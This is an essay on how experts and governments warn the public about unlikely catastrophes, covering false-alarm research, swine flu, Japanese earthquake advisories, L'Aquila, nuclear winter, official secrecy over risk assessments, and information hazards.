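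Ten non-events count heavily against a forecaster who sounded more certain. If each warning had given a 50% chance, the probability of ten non-events would be 1 in 1,024. Stating a number therefore protects a careful forecaster, if people remember it. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers remember only that the boy mentioned a wolf. People also have to count correctly, since ten experts' warnings about the same asteroid count as one non-event if it misses.

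*How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering an alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. One reader objected that the neighbours who answer may have less to lose. If an attack would be only ten times worse for them than answering, they should come only when the chance of a wolf is above 10%, while the shepherd should call whenever it is above 1%. At a 5% chance, the shepherd should therefore call even though the neighbours should not come.

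### Evidence for and against a cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory by threatening volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelling the shocks. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. But these experiments are only a rough guide to how people treat warnings from a weather service they have known for years.

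Tornadoes offer better evidence, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. But they had no data on whether the victims had ignored a warning.

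Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing behaviour. They telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. In their model, the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower when the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher.

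Yet these people hardly noticed the false alarms. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas were false. People's estimates of how often false alarms happened also didn't predict what they did. This makes it hard to see how lost trust could explain the result, and something else about those counties may be responsible. The researchers urge caution, and only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part.

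Other research has found no such effect. Trainor and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found that false alarms did little harm. Demuth, Lazrus and Morss cite a 2016 study by Lindell and colleagues in which false alarms didn't change people's intention to shelter. Nautilus reports that in surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, residents of areas with many false alarms were still among the most likely to seek shelter. A cry-wolf effect probably does exist in some circumstances, but it is weaker and less regular than in the fable.

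How a false alarm affects trust may depend largely on why it was false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning given without good reason. Carnation, Washington, had eight alarms of the second kind in four years, starting in 2020 when a crew set off its dam-failure siren by accident. The mayor now drives to the evacuation site at each alarm and finds nobody else there. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't stop people from responding if they understand the basis for the warning.

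### Fewer warnings or better ones?

Officials who fear the cry-wolf effect can wait for a higher probability before they warn. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, compared this with stating the probability. Students played the manager of a road company, deciding each night whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. To minimize expected cost, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%, because the salt cost 20% as much as the penalty.

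A computer advised some players to salt when the chance of frost reached 10%, and others only when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%. The share of its recommendations that were false alarms fell from 68% at the lowest threshold to 53% at the highest. Players made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on how well they followed the advice or how good their decisions were. Telling players the probability of frost improved both.

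This favours stating the probability, although people who see a low number may trust the warning and still decide that the danger is too unlikely to act on. In an earlier version of the game, players who saw probabilities salted less often than other players when the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, just above the level at which salting was worth its cost. People are presumably more tempted to ignore a 1% chance, which matters for warnings about remote catastrophes.

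Raising the threshold for warnings also means missing more disasters. American tornado forecasters now miss more storms and give people less time to take cover because they raised theirs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Missed disasters also affect trust. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, players spent less on protection when forecasts often gave false alarms. When forecasts often missed dangerous seasons, players stopped believing reassuring forecasts and spent more.

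People may even be rather tolerant of false alarms about rare events. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, by Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, describes a laboratory experiment in which people were willing to pay less for a warning signal that gave more false alarms. But when the event was unlikely, they reduced their offers by less than the extra cost of those alarms justified.

### Swine flu in 1976

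The best-known case of lost trust after a false alarm is the US campaign to vaccinate against swine flu. In early 1976 a swine flu virus infected about 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Most cases were mild, but scientists thought the virus was descended from the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, by the director of the US infectious diseases institute at the time. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

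More than 40 million people received the vaccine, and the disease never reappeared. *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg's report to the incoming health secretary, describes a progressive loss of credibility for the health authorities. The absence of a pandemic was only part of the trouble. The campaign also ran into delays and legal disputes, and some people who had the vaccine developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The usual estimate is about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 430 cases among 43 million. Many people would have accepted that risk during a pandemic, but because none came, the government had harmed healthy people for no benefit.

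The government could have warned people without vaccinating them. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, came to favour making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Stoto (2002), in *The precautionary principle and emerging biological risks*, compares the swine flu campaign with the slow response to HIV in donated blood and finds that health officials tend to either take full action or do nothing.

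Vague warnings made matters worse. In February 1976 the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the New York Times that influenza pandemics came every 11 years. Sencer and Millar (2006) point out in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that in 2005 the same newspaper said 37 years had passed since the last pandemic and "we may be due for another". A reader can't tell from "due" how likely a pandemic is this year, or when to conclude that the forecast was wrong.

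### Japan's earthquake advisories

Japan has tried giving the public a small probability with a fixed end date. On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Miyazaki, at the edge of the Nankai Trough, where the government expects a much larger earthquake at some point. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory that such an earthquake was more likely than usual. The estimate came from a count of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more around the world, 6 of which were followed within a week by one of magnitude 8 or more nearby. The authorities described this 0.4% chance as roughly one in several hundred. It was several times the normal chance for a week.

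The government asked people to check their supplies and escape routes, but to carry on with daily life. Even so, shoppers emptied shelves of bottled water and rice, railways slowed some trains, the resort of Shirahama closed its beaches in peak holiday season, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia. The advisory ended after a week with no large earthquake. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at the Nomura Research Institute, estimated that the advisory would reduce travel spending by ¥196 billion, or about $1.3 billion.

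Whether the advisory was worth that much depends mostly on how many lives it could have saved. At a probability of 0.4%, its expected benefit equals its cost if it would prevent about ¥49 trillion of losses in a large earthquake (¥196 billion divided by 0.004). If a week of extra readiness saved 50,000 lives, that would be nearly ¥1 billion, or $6.6 million, per life. American regulators usually value a life at more than that. But 50,000 is only a guess, and the true cost was lower than ¥196 billion because people who cancelled a holiday could spend the money on something else.

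On 8 December 2025 a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori led to the first advisory under a separate system for northern Japan. The agency put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within a week at about 1%. Officials told residents of 182 municipalities to keep working and travelling as usual, but to be ready to leave at once. Again, no such earthquake came that week. Staying ready disrupts people's lives far less than cancelling a holiday, so it makes sense at a lower probability.

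Two advisories are too few to show whether people will start to ignore them, but the way they are worded may help prevent that. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests that volcano alerts should indicate raised risk rather than predict an eruption, much as fire-danger ratings do. An alert that says only that the danger is higher than usual isn't wrong just because nothing happens.

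### Why experts hesitate to warn

Experts may not expect to be forgiven for a false alarm, even if the public forgives most of them. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants, on whether fear of blame discourages people from warning about unlikely disasters.

In the first, 397 Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. If the virus emerged and there was no vaccine, millions would die. If it never emerged, the money would be wasted. Half the participants were told that their names would be public and half that they would stay anonymous. Both groups were told that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public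 group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90, respectively.

Another study tested whether a low probability makes people more willing to pay to warn anonymously. Some participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people. Others imagined one with a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the storm was unlikely (3.67 against 3.24). Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases.

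People with relevant experience answered in a similar way. In the United States, 498 elected local officials wanted anonymity more when warning of a 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue than of a 99% chance of losing $1 million, though the difference was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A group of 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning about an unlikely but major risk from AI than about a likely, smaller one (3.56 against 2.96). These fears have some basis, since judges and lawyers considered a warning less justified if the danger hadn't materialised.

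These situations were all imagined, and the effects were moderate. Even in the public group, the average was above the midpoint of the scale, so people leaned towards warning. Real experts may have more to lose. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of fears that the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth, argues that a physicist who spoke out would be a "laughingstock" if nothing happened and would have little time to benefit from being right if the Earth were destroyed. It found no sign that the risk was close to alarming, but argued that physicists' public agreement was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

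Caviola and colleagues propose systems that let experts warn anonymously while making their evidence and qualifications public. The experiment guaranteed that anonymous warnings would be taken seriously, but real ones may not be. Anonymity also prevents the remedy that *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* recommends, which is to keep a record of whose warnings are reliable. A trusted body could partly solve this by checking each expert's identity and publishing all of that person's warnings under one pseudonym.

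Other findings suggest simpler remedies. People blamed a warner less for a false alarm if the warner had said how unlikely the danger was. They were also more willing to warn if someone else had warned first, which may be why AI researchers have often issued joint letters. Institutions could also ask their experts every year for a list of unlikely dangers, so that experts could name one in answer to a question instead of having to volunteer a warning.

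### False reassurance in L'Aquila

Reassuring the public is usually safer for an official than warning them. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, an official who says there is no danger will seem to have been right 99 times out of 100. In the Italian city of L'Aquila, an earthquake struck in 2009 after an official had reassured residents.

Small earthquakes had been shaking the area around L'Aquila for months when Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, began predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas. Seismologists don't consider this method reliable, and the authorities reported Giuliani for spreading alarm. On 31 March 2009 the Civil Protection Department brought a panel of experts to the city. In a recorded telephone call, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public. His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told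 a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

The claim about energy was wrong, because small shocks release far too little energy to prevent a large earthquake. They also make one somewhat more likely, though still improbable. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Some families told the court that their relatives would normally have gone outside after a tremor but had stayed in bed because of the reassurance.

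In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had given careless and misleading reassurance, though many newspapers reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but reduced his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in 2015.

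The first court may have judged the experts partly by the outcome. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants, in which people who learned of a harmful outcome thought it had been more probable all along and blamed the person responsible more.

Instead of predicting an earthquake or ruling one out, officials could have said that a large one was unlikely but more likely than usual, and that people in weak buildings might want to take precautions. Thomas van Stiphout and colleagues later calculated that the probability was too low to justify the cost of evacuating the whole city. Sleeping elsewhere for a few nights costs a family much less, and could be worthwhile if they live in an old stone house.

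### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

Some scientists do warn loudly about unproven dangers. On 30 October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of Parade, a magazine that came with many American Sunday newspapers, that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could block sunlight and freeze much of the world. A two-day conference in Washington, with a satellite link to Soviet scientists, began the next day. The technical paper, by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, did not appear in Science until 23 December.

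In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton nuclear war lowered mid-continent temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Sagan also argued in Foreign Affairs that a war using more than roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads might cause such a catastrophe, and that the superpowers should reduce their arsenals below that threshold.

Critics objected that Sagan had gone to the public before the paper was out and had drawn political conclusions from a crude model. About a hundred scientists had already discussed the work at a closed meeting that April, but the model was indeed crude. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans to supply heat and no winds to carry it. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which some people called "nuclear autumn". They thought the most apocalyptic outcomes were extremely improbable,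 but that crop failures could still kill more people than the explosions.

Sagan's credibility suffered again in 1991, after he predicted that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming across South Asia. The smoke didn't rise high enough, and Sagan later admitted the mistake. The episode showed that smoke from some large fires stays low, but it didn't test what smoke from burning cities would do.

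From 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues revived the warning using modern climate models. They found that smoke in the upper atmosphere could last for years, so even a war between India and Pakistan might cool the world. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Both results depend on how much smoke reaches the upper atmosphere, and researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated in 2018 that a regional war would send up far less than Robock's group had assumed.

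In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed the whole chain of effects, from nuclear explosions to fires, smoke, climate and food. They considered severe global effects a serious possibility but found large uncertainties at every step, particularly about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Sagan was right that the danger deserved public attention, but the temperatures predicted in 1983 were far less certain than they sounded. If he had presented them as the severe end of a wide range, the milder results of 1986 would have looked less like a retraction.

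## When do governments keep catastrophic risk assessments secret, and what follows?

Carl Sagan could write about nuclear winter in a Sunday magazine because nobody had classified the idea. Thirty years earlier, most of the people who understood the hydrogen bomb worked for governments and risked prison if they discussed what they knew. A few ministers and officials decided how much to tell the public, and the archives now show the reasons they gave each other.

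A government that keeps a risk assessment secret usually gives at least one of four reasons:

- Sources: the text may reveal how the government found something out, for example from an agent or an intercepted message, and an enemy could then cut off the supply.
- Vulnerabilities: a list of weak points, such as power stations or low fuel stocks, could show an enemy where an attack would do the most damage.
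- Diplomacy: other governments may take offence, for instance at a forecast that their country will fall apart.
- Frank advice: officials may soften their conclusions if they expect to see them in a newspaper.

The order on classification that President Barack Obama signed in 2009 forbade American officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment. It also did not list fear of alarming the public as a reason for classification, though officials had repeatedly raised that fear when they discussed the hydrogen bomb.

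### The hydrogen bomb in the United States

In April 1952 the US State Department set up a panel of five advisers on disarmament. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, chaired the panel, and its members included Allen Dulles, who soon became head of the CIA. By September the advisers were wondering whether to write a report at all. According to a note in the Truman Library (1952), they worried that it would leak and that reporters like the Alsops, two well-known columnists, would keep prying until they got hold of it.

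On 1 November 1952 the United States tested its first hydrogen device, which was almost 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The State Department's disarmament panel reported in January 1953, and its main advice was to tell the public more. johnw's newsletter article *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel* quotes the central passages. The panel wanted the government to explain how destructive the new weapons were, and that the Soviet Union might have a thousand bombs within a few years and five thousand a few years after that. It wanted to keep secret how to build the weapons. It thought that members of Congress and senior officials needed this information about the danger as much as the public did, and that the government would make better policy if more people could think about the problem.

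The panel also considered the danger that candour might lead frightened Americans to demand an attack on the Soviet Union before it had its own hydrogen bombs. This is a more serious objection than the fear of panic, because voters can influence a government, and the American military had already drawn up plans for such an attack.

Of the four reasons for secrecy, protecting intelligence sources fits the Soviet figures best. Soviet leaders knew how many bombs they planned to build, so secrecy hid the number mainly from Americans. But publishing an exact estimate would have shown Soviet leaders how accurate American intelligence was. A round number for several years ahead would have revealed much less.

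President Dwight Eisenhower and his National Security Council approved the idea behind Operation Candor in May 1953. An August 1953 magazine article, *Operation Candor*, describes a planned series of television and radio speeches by the president and his cabinet. Eisenhower believed that people often opposed necessary programmes because they didn't fully understand them. But he found the drafts of his own speech too gloomy and did not want to terrify the country, according to *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*.

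Eisenhower's eventual speech, "Atoms for Peace", given at the United Nations on 8 December 1953, included some of what the panel had wanted. He said that hydrogen weapons had the force of millions of tons of TNT, and that the American stockpile was many times more powerful than all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. But he gave no forecast of Soviet numbers, and people remember the speech for its proposal that countries share nuclear material for peaceful uses. Including a hopeful proposal fits the research on efficacy, although this one did little to protect people from nuclear weapons.

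### What allies could know

Days before the speech, the National Security Council had adopted a policy on what to tell friendly governments. Lay, in *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary*, sets out the division:

| Selected allies could learn | No foreign government could learn |
|---|---|
| The effects of weapons of every size | How to design and build a weapon |
| Roughly how many weapons would support NATO in a war | The size of the American stockpile |
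| Estimates of Soviet atomic strength | Total American capability, in precise terms |
| How to defend soldiers and civilians | Where the weapons were, unless a host country had to agree |

The aims were partly self-interested. Better-informed allies would plan their own defences, keep supplying uranium, and be more willing to support the United States if it used atomic weapons.

The Council assumed that much of what it told allies would leak to the Soviet Union, and took this into account in choosing what to release. Whether it would matter if an enemy read the information is a useful test for any secret. The Council apparently thought the harm from the Soviets learning the weapons' general effects was bearable, so it would have been hard to argue that national security required keeping those effects from Americans.

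The public nevertheless waited more than a year for an official account of fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion spreads downwind. By then people knew that something was wrong, because an American test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954 had contaminated about 7,000 square miles and made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill.

On 3 February 1955 the National Security Council discussed whether to publish a statement. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 235th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows that little of the argument concerned military secrets. Robert Cutler, an aide to Eisenhower, worried about how the Soviet and Chinese governments would react. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, feared great public concern if Britain and America issued statements at the same time. Joseph Dodge, a former budget director, feared that people would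 demand more money for civil defence.

Dodge was counting as a cost what is normally part of the benefit of a warning, that people ask their government to protect them.

The administration also had reasons to publish. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said civil defence officials had been asking for a statement for months. Eisenhower thought his administration had badly neglected civil defence, and he didn't want Americans to learn about fallout from the British government, which was about to publish its own account. His only recorded worry about military secrets was in a letter the day before, when he asked whether the draft needed so many figures for weapon size, since they might hint at what the United States had tested.

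The Commission released the statement on 15 February. The Council told other agencies to hold their announcements for about two weeks while officials studied how people reacted. These officials looked mainly at reactions abroad and advised that no further delay was needed.

Even advice on informing the public could be secret. A later panel on the human effects of nuclear weapons wrote in a top secret report, now in a State Department collection, that Americans needed "effective knowledge" to face the nuclear age. The National Security Council's *Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development* (1957) records how planners responded to the panel's suggestions. They feared that a public education campaign might cause apathy or hysteria, and asked whether foreigners would see it as a sign that the United States was preparing its people for war.

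### The Strath report in Britain

In the winter of 1954–55, William Strath, who headed the British government's war planning secretariat, led a group that studied an attack on Britain with ten hydrogen bombs of ten megatons each. *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation* (Hall, 2026) summarises the group's findings. An attack without warning would kill 12 million people and seriously injure another four million, together nearly a third of the population. Almost nowhere in the country would be safe from fallout, and civil control might collapse for a time in the worst-hit areas.

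Strath's group offered few remedies. The government could not afford good shelters for everyone, so households and employers would have to provide their own. Evacuating the cities would save lives only if it started early, but starting early might set off a much larger, unorganised flight.

On 25 March 1955 Norman Brook, the cabinet secretary, wrote a note, *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb* (Brook, 1955), on how ministers should use the findings. He suggested that the government should not emphasise the dangers to the public until it could also tell people how to protect themselves, and that it should release more information only where civil defence planning required it.

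This is an argument from efficacy, and later research on fear appeals supports only part of it. Advice on what to do helps, but leaving it out doesn't seem to do harm. Brook's rule also implies that the public would never be told about a danger that has no affordable remedy. In February 1955 the government had announced that Britain would build its own hydrogen bomb. People could reasonably want to know what a nuclear war would do to them before deciding whether they agreed, even if they couldn't build a shelter.

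Some of the four reasons did apply to parts of this work. Brook's note discusses weak points in oil and food supplies, and the risk that central government would stop working. Its assumption that Britain would have about seven days' warning of an attack would also have interested Soviet intelligence. But none of this explains why the estimate of 12 million deaths had to be secret, since Soviet planners knew the size of their own bombs and could work out how many people lived in British cities.

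The government also tried to limit what others broadcast. *Low Conspiracy?* (Goodwin 2005), which draws on BBC and government files, reports that in December 1954 the Postmaster General, Lord De La Warr, asked to see the script of any BBC programme about nuclear weapons in advance. The BBC's chairman objected in writing, but at a meeting on 15 February 1955 he agreed to keep in close touch with the Ministry of Defence, an arrangement that left fewer documents.

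Harold Macmillan, the defence minister, said at that meeting that the government did not want to keep people in complete ignorance, but feared they would decide the bomb was so terrible that there was no point in helping with civil defence. He was worried about fatalism rather than panic, and he had some grounds for this. After the Bikini test, Coventry's city council had refused to run its civil defence corps because it thought hydrogen bombs made defence useless. The council's view was reasonable given the facts that Strath's group was collecting.

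An internal BBC paper then allowed debates on whether Britain should make the bomb but questioned whether programmes should cover the symptoms of fallout. That summer, staff told the physicist Joseph Rotblat to leave fallout radiation out of a talk he was preparing for the television programme Panorama, and he refused to take part. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, another critic of nuclear weapons, still appeared. Goodwin can't trace every step from ministers to producers, and BBC managers may have been more cautious than the government required. But the restrictions left viewers without some of the facts they needed to judge the opinions they heard about the bomb.

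Rotblat had planned to say that a dozen hydrogen bombs in well-chosen places could cover almost all of Britain in deadly fallout. He worked outside government and kept to what he called hard facts, yet his conclusion was close to the one in Strath's secret report.

The Strath Committee's report stayed secret until after the Soviet Union collapsed, but it is hard to say exactly when the secrecy ended. The government withheld a defence ministry file on the report until 1993, according to The National Archives' catalogue entry for the file, *Thermo-nuclear weapons fall-out*. *Strath Committee*, an encyclopedia entry, dates the report's declassification to April 2002. Another file, which includes the maps, opened in April 2004, according to The National Archives' *Thermo-nuclear weapons*.

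### Britain's classified assessment and public register

British officials now use a classified National Security Risk Assessment, which comes in two editions marked Official-Sensitive and Secret. The public can read a shorter version called the National Risk Register. For each danger, departments describe a reasonable worst case and estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

A committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, examined this system during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) concluded that the government "defaults to secrecy too readily". Committee members had read the Official-Sensitive edition in June 2021 and decided that much of it should be public. Their judgement is therefore more credible than most complaints about secrecy, which come from people who haven't seen the withheld material, though the members didn't claim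 to have read the Secret edition.

The committee objected to secrecy mainly on practical grounds. Local emergency planners, charities and companies have to respond to disasters, but they struggled to get the information they needed to prepare. Secrecy also limited outside criticism of the assessment. Nine expert groups checked some of the risks, but outsiders could not easily find out who belonged to them. Ian Lisk, who chaired a partnership of public bodies that reviews natural hazards, told the committee that some of its agencies lacked the clearance to review the whole assessment. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the assessment, said that finding independent people to challenge it was probably his highest priority for the next round.

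A simple calculation shows why more readers could help. Suppose an assessment contains a serious mistake and each expert who reads it has a 10% chance of noticing. With five readers, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

With 50 expert readers, it is 99.5%. This assumes that they think independently, but experts in the same field often share blind spots.

Publishing a risk assessment does not ensure that its errors are corrected, as Britain's pandemic planning shows. In 2017 the government's public risk register estimated that an outbreak of a new infectious disease, a category that included coronaviruses such as SARS, might kill up to 100 people in Britain. The estimate had been public for more than two years without being corrected when Covid-19 arrived, which killed more than 200,000. The register also warned that pandemic influenza could kill as many as 750,000 people,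 so the government had considered a disaster on the right scale but expected it from a different virus. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The register gave the figure of 100 but little of the reasoning behind it, so a virologist reading it could not tell why officials thought a new coronavirus would stop spreading so soon. David Blagden, a specialist in international security, told the House of Lords committee that openness would let outsiders question such assumptions. He accepted some secrecy about deliberate attacks but saw much less need for it with accidents and natural hazards.

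In its 2022 reply to the Lords, the government accepted the case for more openness but did not agree to publish the classified assessment. The register published in August 2023 was much closer to the classified assessment than earlier editions had been. It covered 89 risks and gave a scenario and a range of probabilities for most of them. The worst-case pandemic scenario now involved 840,000 deaths and was no longer specific to influenza. In July 2025 the government also published a separate analysis of chronic risks, which build up over years. It still withholds or simplifies details that might help an attacker, which is roughly the limit on disclosure that Blagden had suggested.

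The Lords wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience to audit the government's preparations, including those the government prefers not to discuss, but ministers did not create it. As a result, ministers and officials still decide what to leave out of the public register, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they left something out to protect the country or to shield the department from criticism.

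### Three assessments of environmental decline

Britain, Australia and the United States have treated forecasts of ecological damage, such as dying coral reefs, very differently from one another. These forecasts should be easier to publish than studies of nuclear attack, because nobody can use them as weapons.

Ministers released the British assessment of ecosystem collapse on 20 January 2026 instead of the previous autumn. They released only part of it, and only after a freedom of information request. Newspapers reported that the prime minister's office had held it back because it seemed too negative. That motive would be embarrassment rather than national security, but it is uncertain, because governments also delay reports when departments disagree or another announcement takes priority.

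The published text includes some unwelcome judgements, such as the UK government's conclusion that the country would probably be unable to maintain its food security if ecosystem collapse led countries to compete for food, unless it made its food supply much more resilient. Britain imports about 40% of its food and relies partly on foreign fertiliser. This dependence is a vulnerability, but the import figures were already public, so an enemy would learn little from seeing them repeated.

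Australia's Office of National Intelligence completed an assessment of the security risks of climate change in 2022. The government had promised the study before that year's election but then refused to publish it, mainly because it said release could harm national security. Retired military leaders have pressed for its release, and some critics suspect that the government is withholding it because the findings are too alarming. Nobody outside government can check either explanation. *Climate Risk Assessment*, a Senate committee report (Parliament of Australia, 2025), recommends that the government table a declassified version within three months.

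That proposal accepts that withholding some passages may be justified. For example, a forecast that a Pacific neighbour will lose its farmland or its government could damage relations. Australia publishes a National Climate Risk Assessment, which covers the physical and economic dangers at home, so the public already has much of the science but not the intelligence agency's view of how other countries will react.

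In October 2021 the United States published a National Intelligence Estimate on climate change. These estimates are its intelligence agencies' most authoritative assessments and are usually classified. This one looked ahead to 2040 and named 11 countries that the agencies thought especially vulnerable to climate change, including India, Pakistan, Iraq and Colombia. The American government has important relations with all four. Any diplomatic damage would be hard to see from outside, but officials evidently thought it was acceptable.

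The American example weakens the claim that an intelligence assessment of climate change can't be public, but it doesn't show that Australia could safely publish its own assessment unchanged. This is because an assessment written for ministers may contain material from agents or allied governments, which authors who expect publication can leave out.

### Does secrecy hide facts or judgements?

Critics of secrecy often argue that these assessments rest mostly on open sources, so governments are hiding their judgements rather than facts. This seems largely right for environmental risks. The UK government says its ecosystem assessment draws on scientific literature and expert judgement, and the text cites published research throughout. For instance, it gives the likely threshold for the Amazon's collapse as 20% to 25% deforestation, combined with warming and fires, and current deforestation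 as 17%.

The government mainly added its view of the consequences for migration, conflict and food. It had high confidence that critical ecosystems are degrading, but only moderate confidence in the harm to people and lower confidence in the security risks. Its view of the consequences was therefore the most speculative part of the assessment and would have gained the most from criticism. It was also the part that outsiders could least easily have produced themselves.

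Publication has already made some criticism possible. One passage of the assessment gives a realistic possibility of some ecosystems starting to collapse "from 2030", while another gives the date as "by 2030 or sooner". Someone planning food supplies would want to know which is right.

The argument is much weaker for weapons and deliberate attacks. Rotblat could estimate the reach of fallout, but he could not have calculated the size of the American stockpile from newspapers. The Soviet bomb numbers that Oppenheimer's panel wanted to publish came partly from intelligence. A weapon design is dangerous no matter who worked it out, which raises a separate question about whether to publish methods.

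Public facts can also become more sensitive when someone puts them together. If a hundred engineering reports each mention one weak point in the electricity grid, a government list that ranks all hundred by the damage an attack would do could save an attacker months of work. This problem can also apply to natural hazards, because a solar storm and a saboteur may disable the same equipment. In its pages on space weather, the House of Lords committee warned that the emergency services' communications depended on satellite navigation. It could print this because the Royal Academy of Engineering had already published it in 2013, but a complete ranking of such weaknesses would be more sensitive.

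Governments can have diplomatic reasons to keep a judgement secret even when all the facts behind it are public. Everyone may know that a friendly country is running out of water, but its government will react differently if an ally officially predicts its collapse. Secrecy can also help officials give frank advice. Both reasons are easy to abuse, because a minister embarrassed by a forecast can describe the problem as diplomatic or say that officials need privacy.

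If the facts are public, keeping the government's judgement of them secret mostly affects citizens. A hostile government's analysts can read the same papers on coral reefs. Voters can read them too, but they can't tell whether ministers have accepted the conclusions, and so can't ask why ministers have done so little in response. Scientists had described fallout in public by 1955. Brook's note is valuable to historians because it shows that senior officials believed the danger was real while they advised ministers not to stress it.

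When ministers cite national security, someone outside the government can sometimes check the claim. The Lords committee read a classified text and told the public that much of the secrecy was unnecessary, without revealing the text's contents. If ministers gave a parliamentary committee access to the unpublished British and Australian assessments, it could do the same and say which of the four reasons, if any, applied to the missing passages.

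## Can a danger be disclosed without helping someone to cause it?

The British government could have published its estimate of deaths from hydrogen bombs without teaching anyone to build one. Some other dangers are harder to disclose safely, because anyone who can explain them properly has learned part of how to cause them.

An information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), is true information that is dangerous to spread. It can be detailed data, such as a bomb design, or a general idea, such as using nuclear fission in a bomb. Drawing attention to an idea that is already public can also do harm, because people looking for a weapon may not know which ideas are promising. In a 1999 memo that a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had noticed such weapons only because its enemies kept saying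 how easy they were to make.

A warning can usually describe a danger and its consequences without explaining how to cause it, and the public seldom needs to know the method to prepare or to debate policy. But a warning can hint at the method even when it leaves out the details. Claims that the weapons were easy to make gave such a hint, and Al-Zawahiri had noticed them.

Under the C/B rule, an information hazard adds to C, the cost of telling, but only by the extra harm that telling causes. If an attacker would have worked out the method a month later, publishing it takes away one month of safety. Paul Scharre, a security analyst, suggested a similar test in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018), where he said that one reason to suppress a harmful finding is that it is hard to discover but easy to reproduce.

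### How computer security handles it

Computer security has a routine for this, called coordinated or responsible disclosure:

1. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever maintains the software.
2. The maintainers check it and write a repair, often against a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days.
3. The maintainers release the repair and users install it.
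4. The researcher publishes the details, so that others can learn from the mistake.

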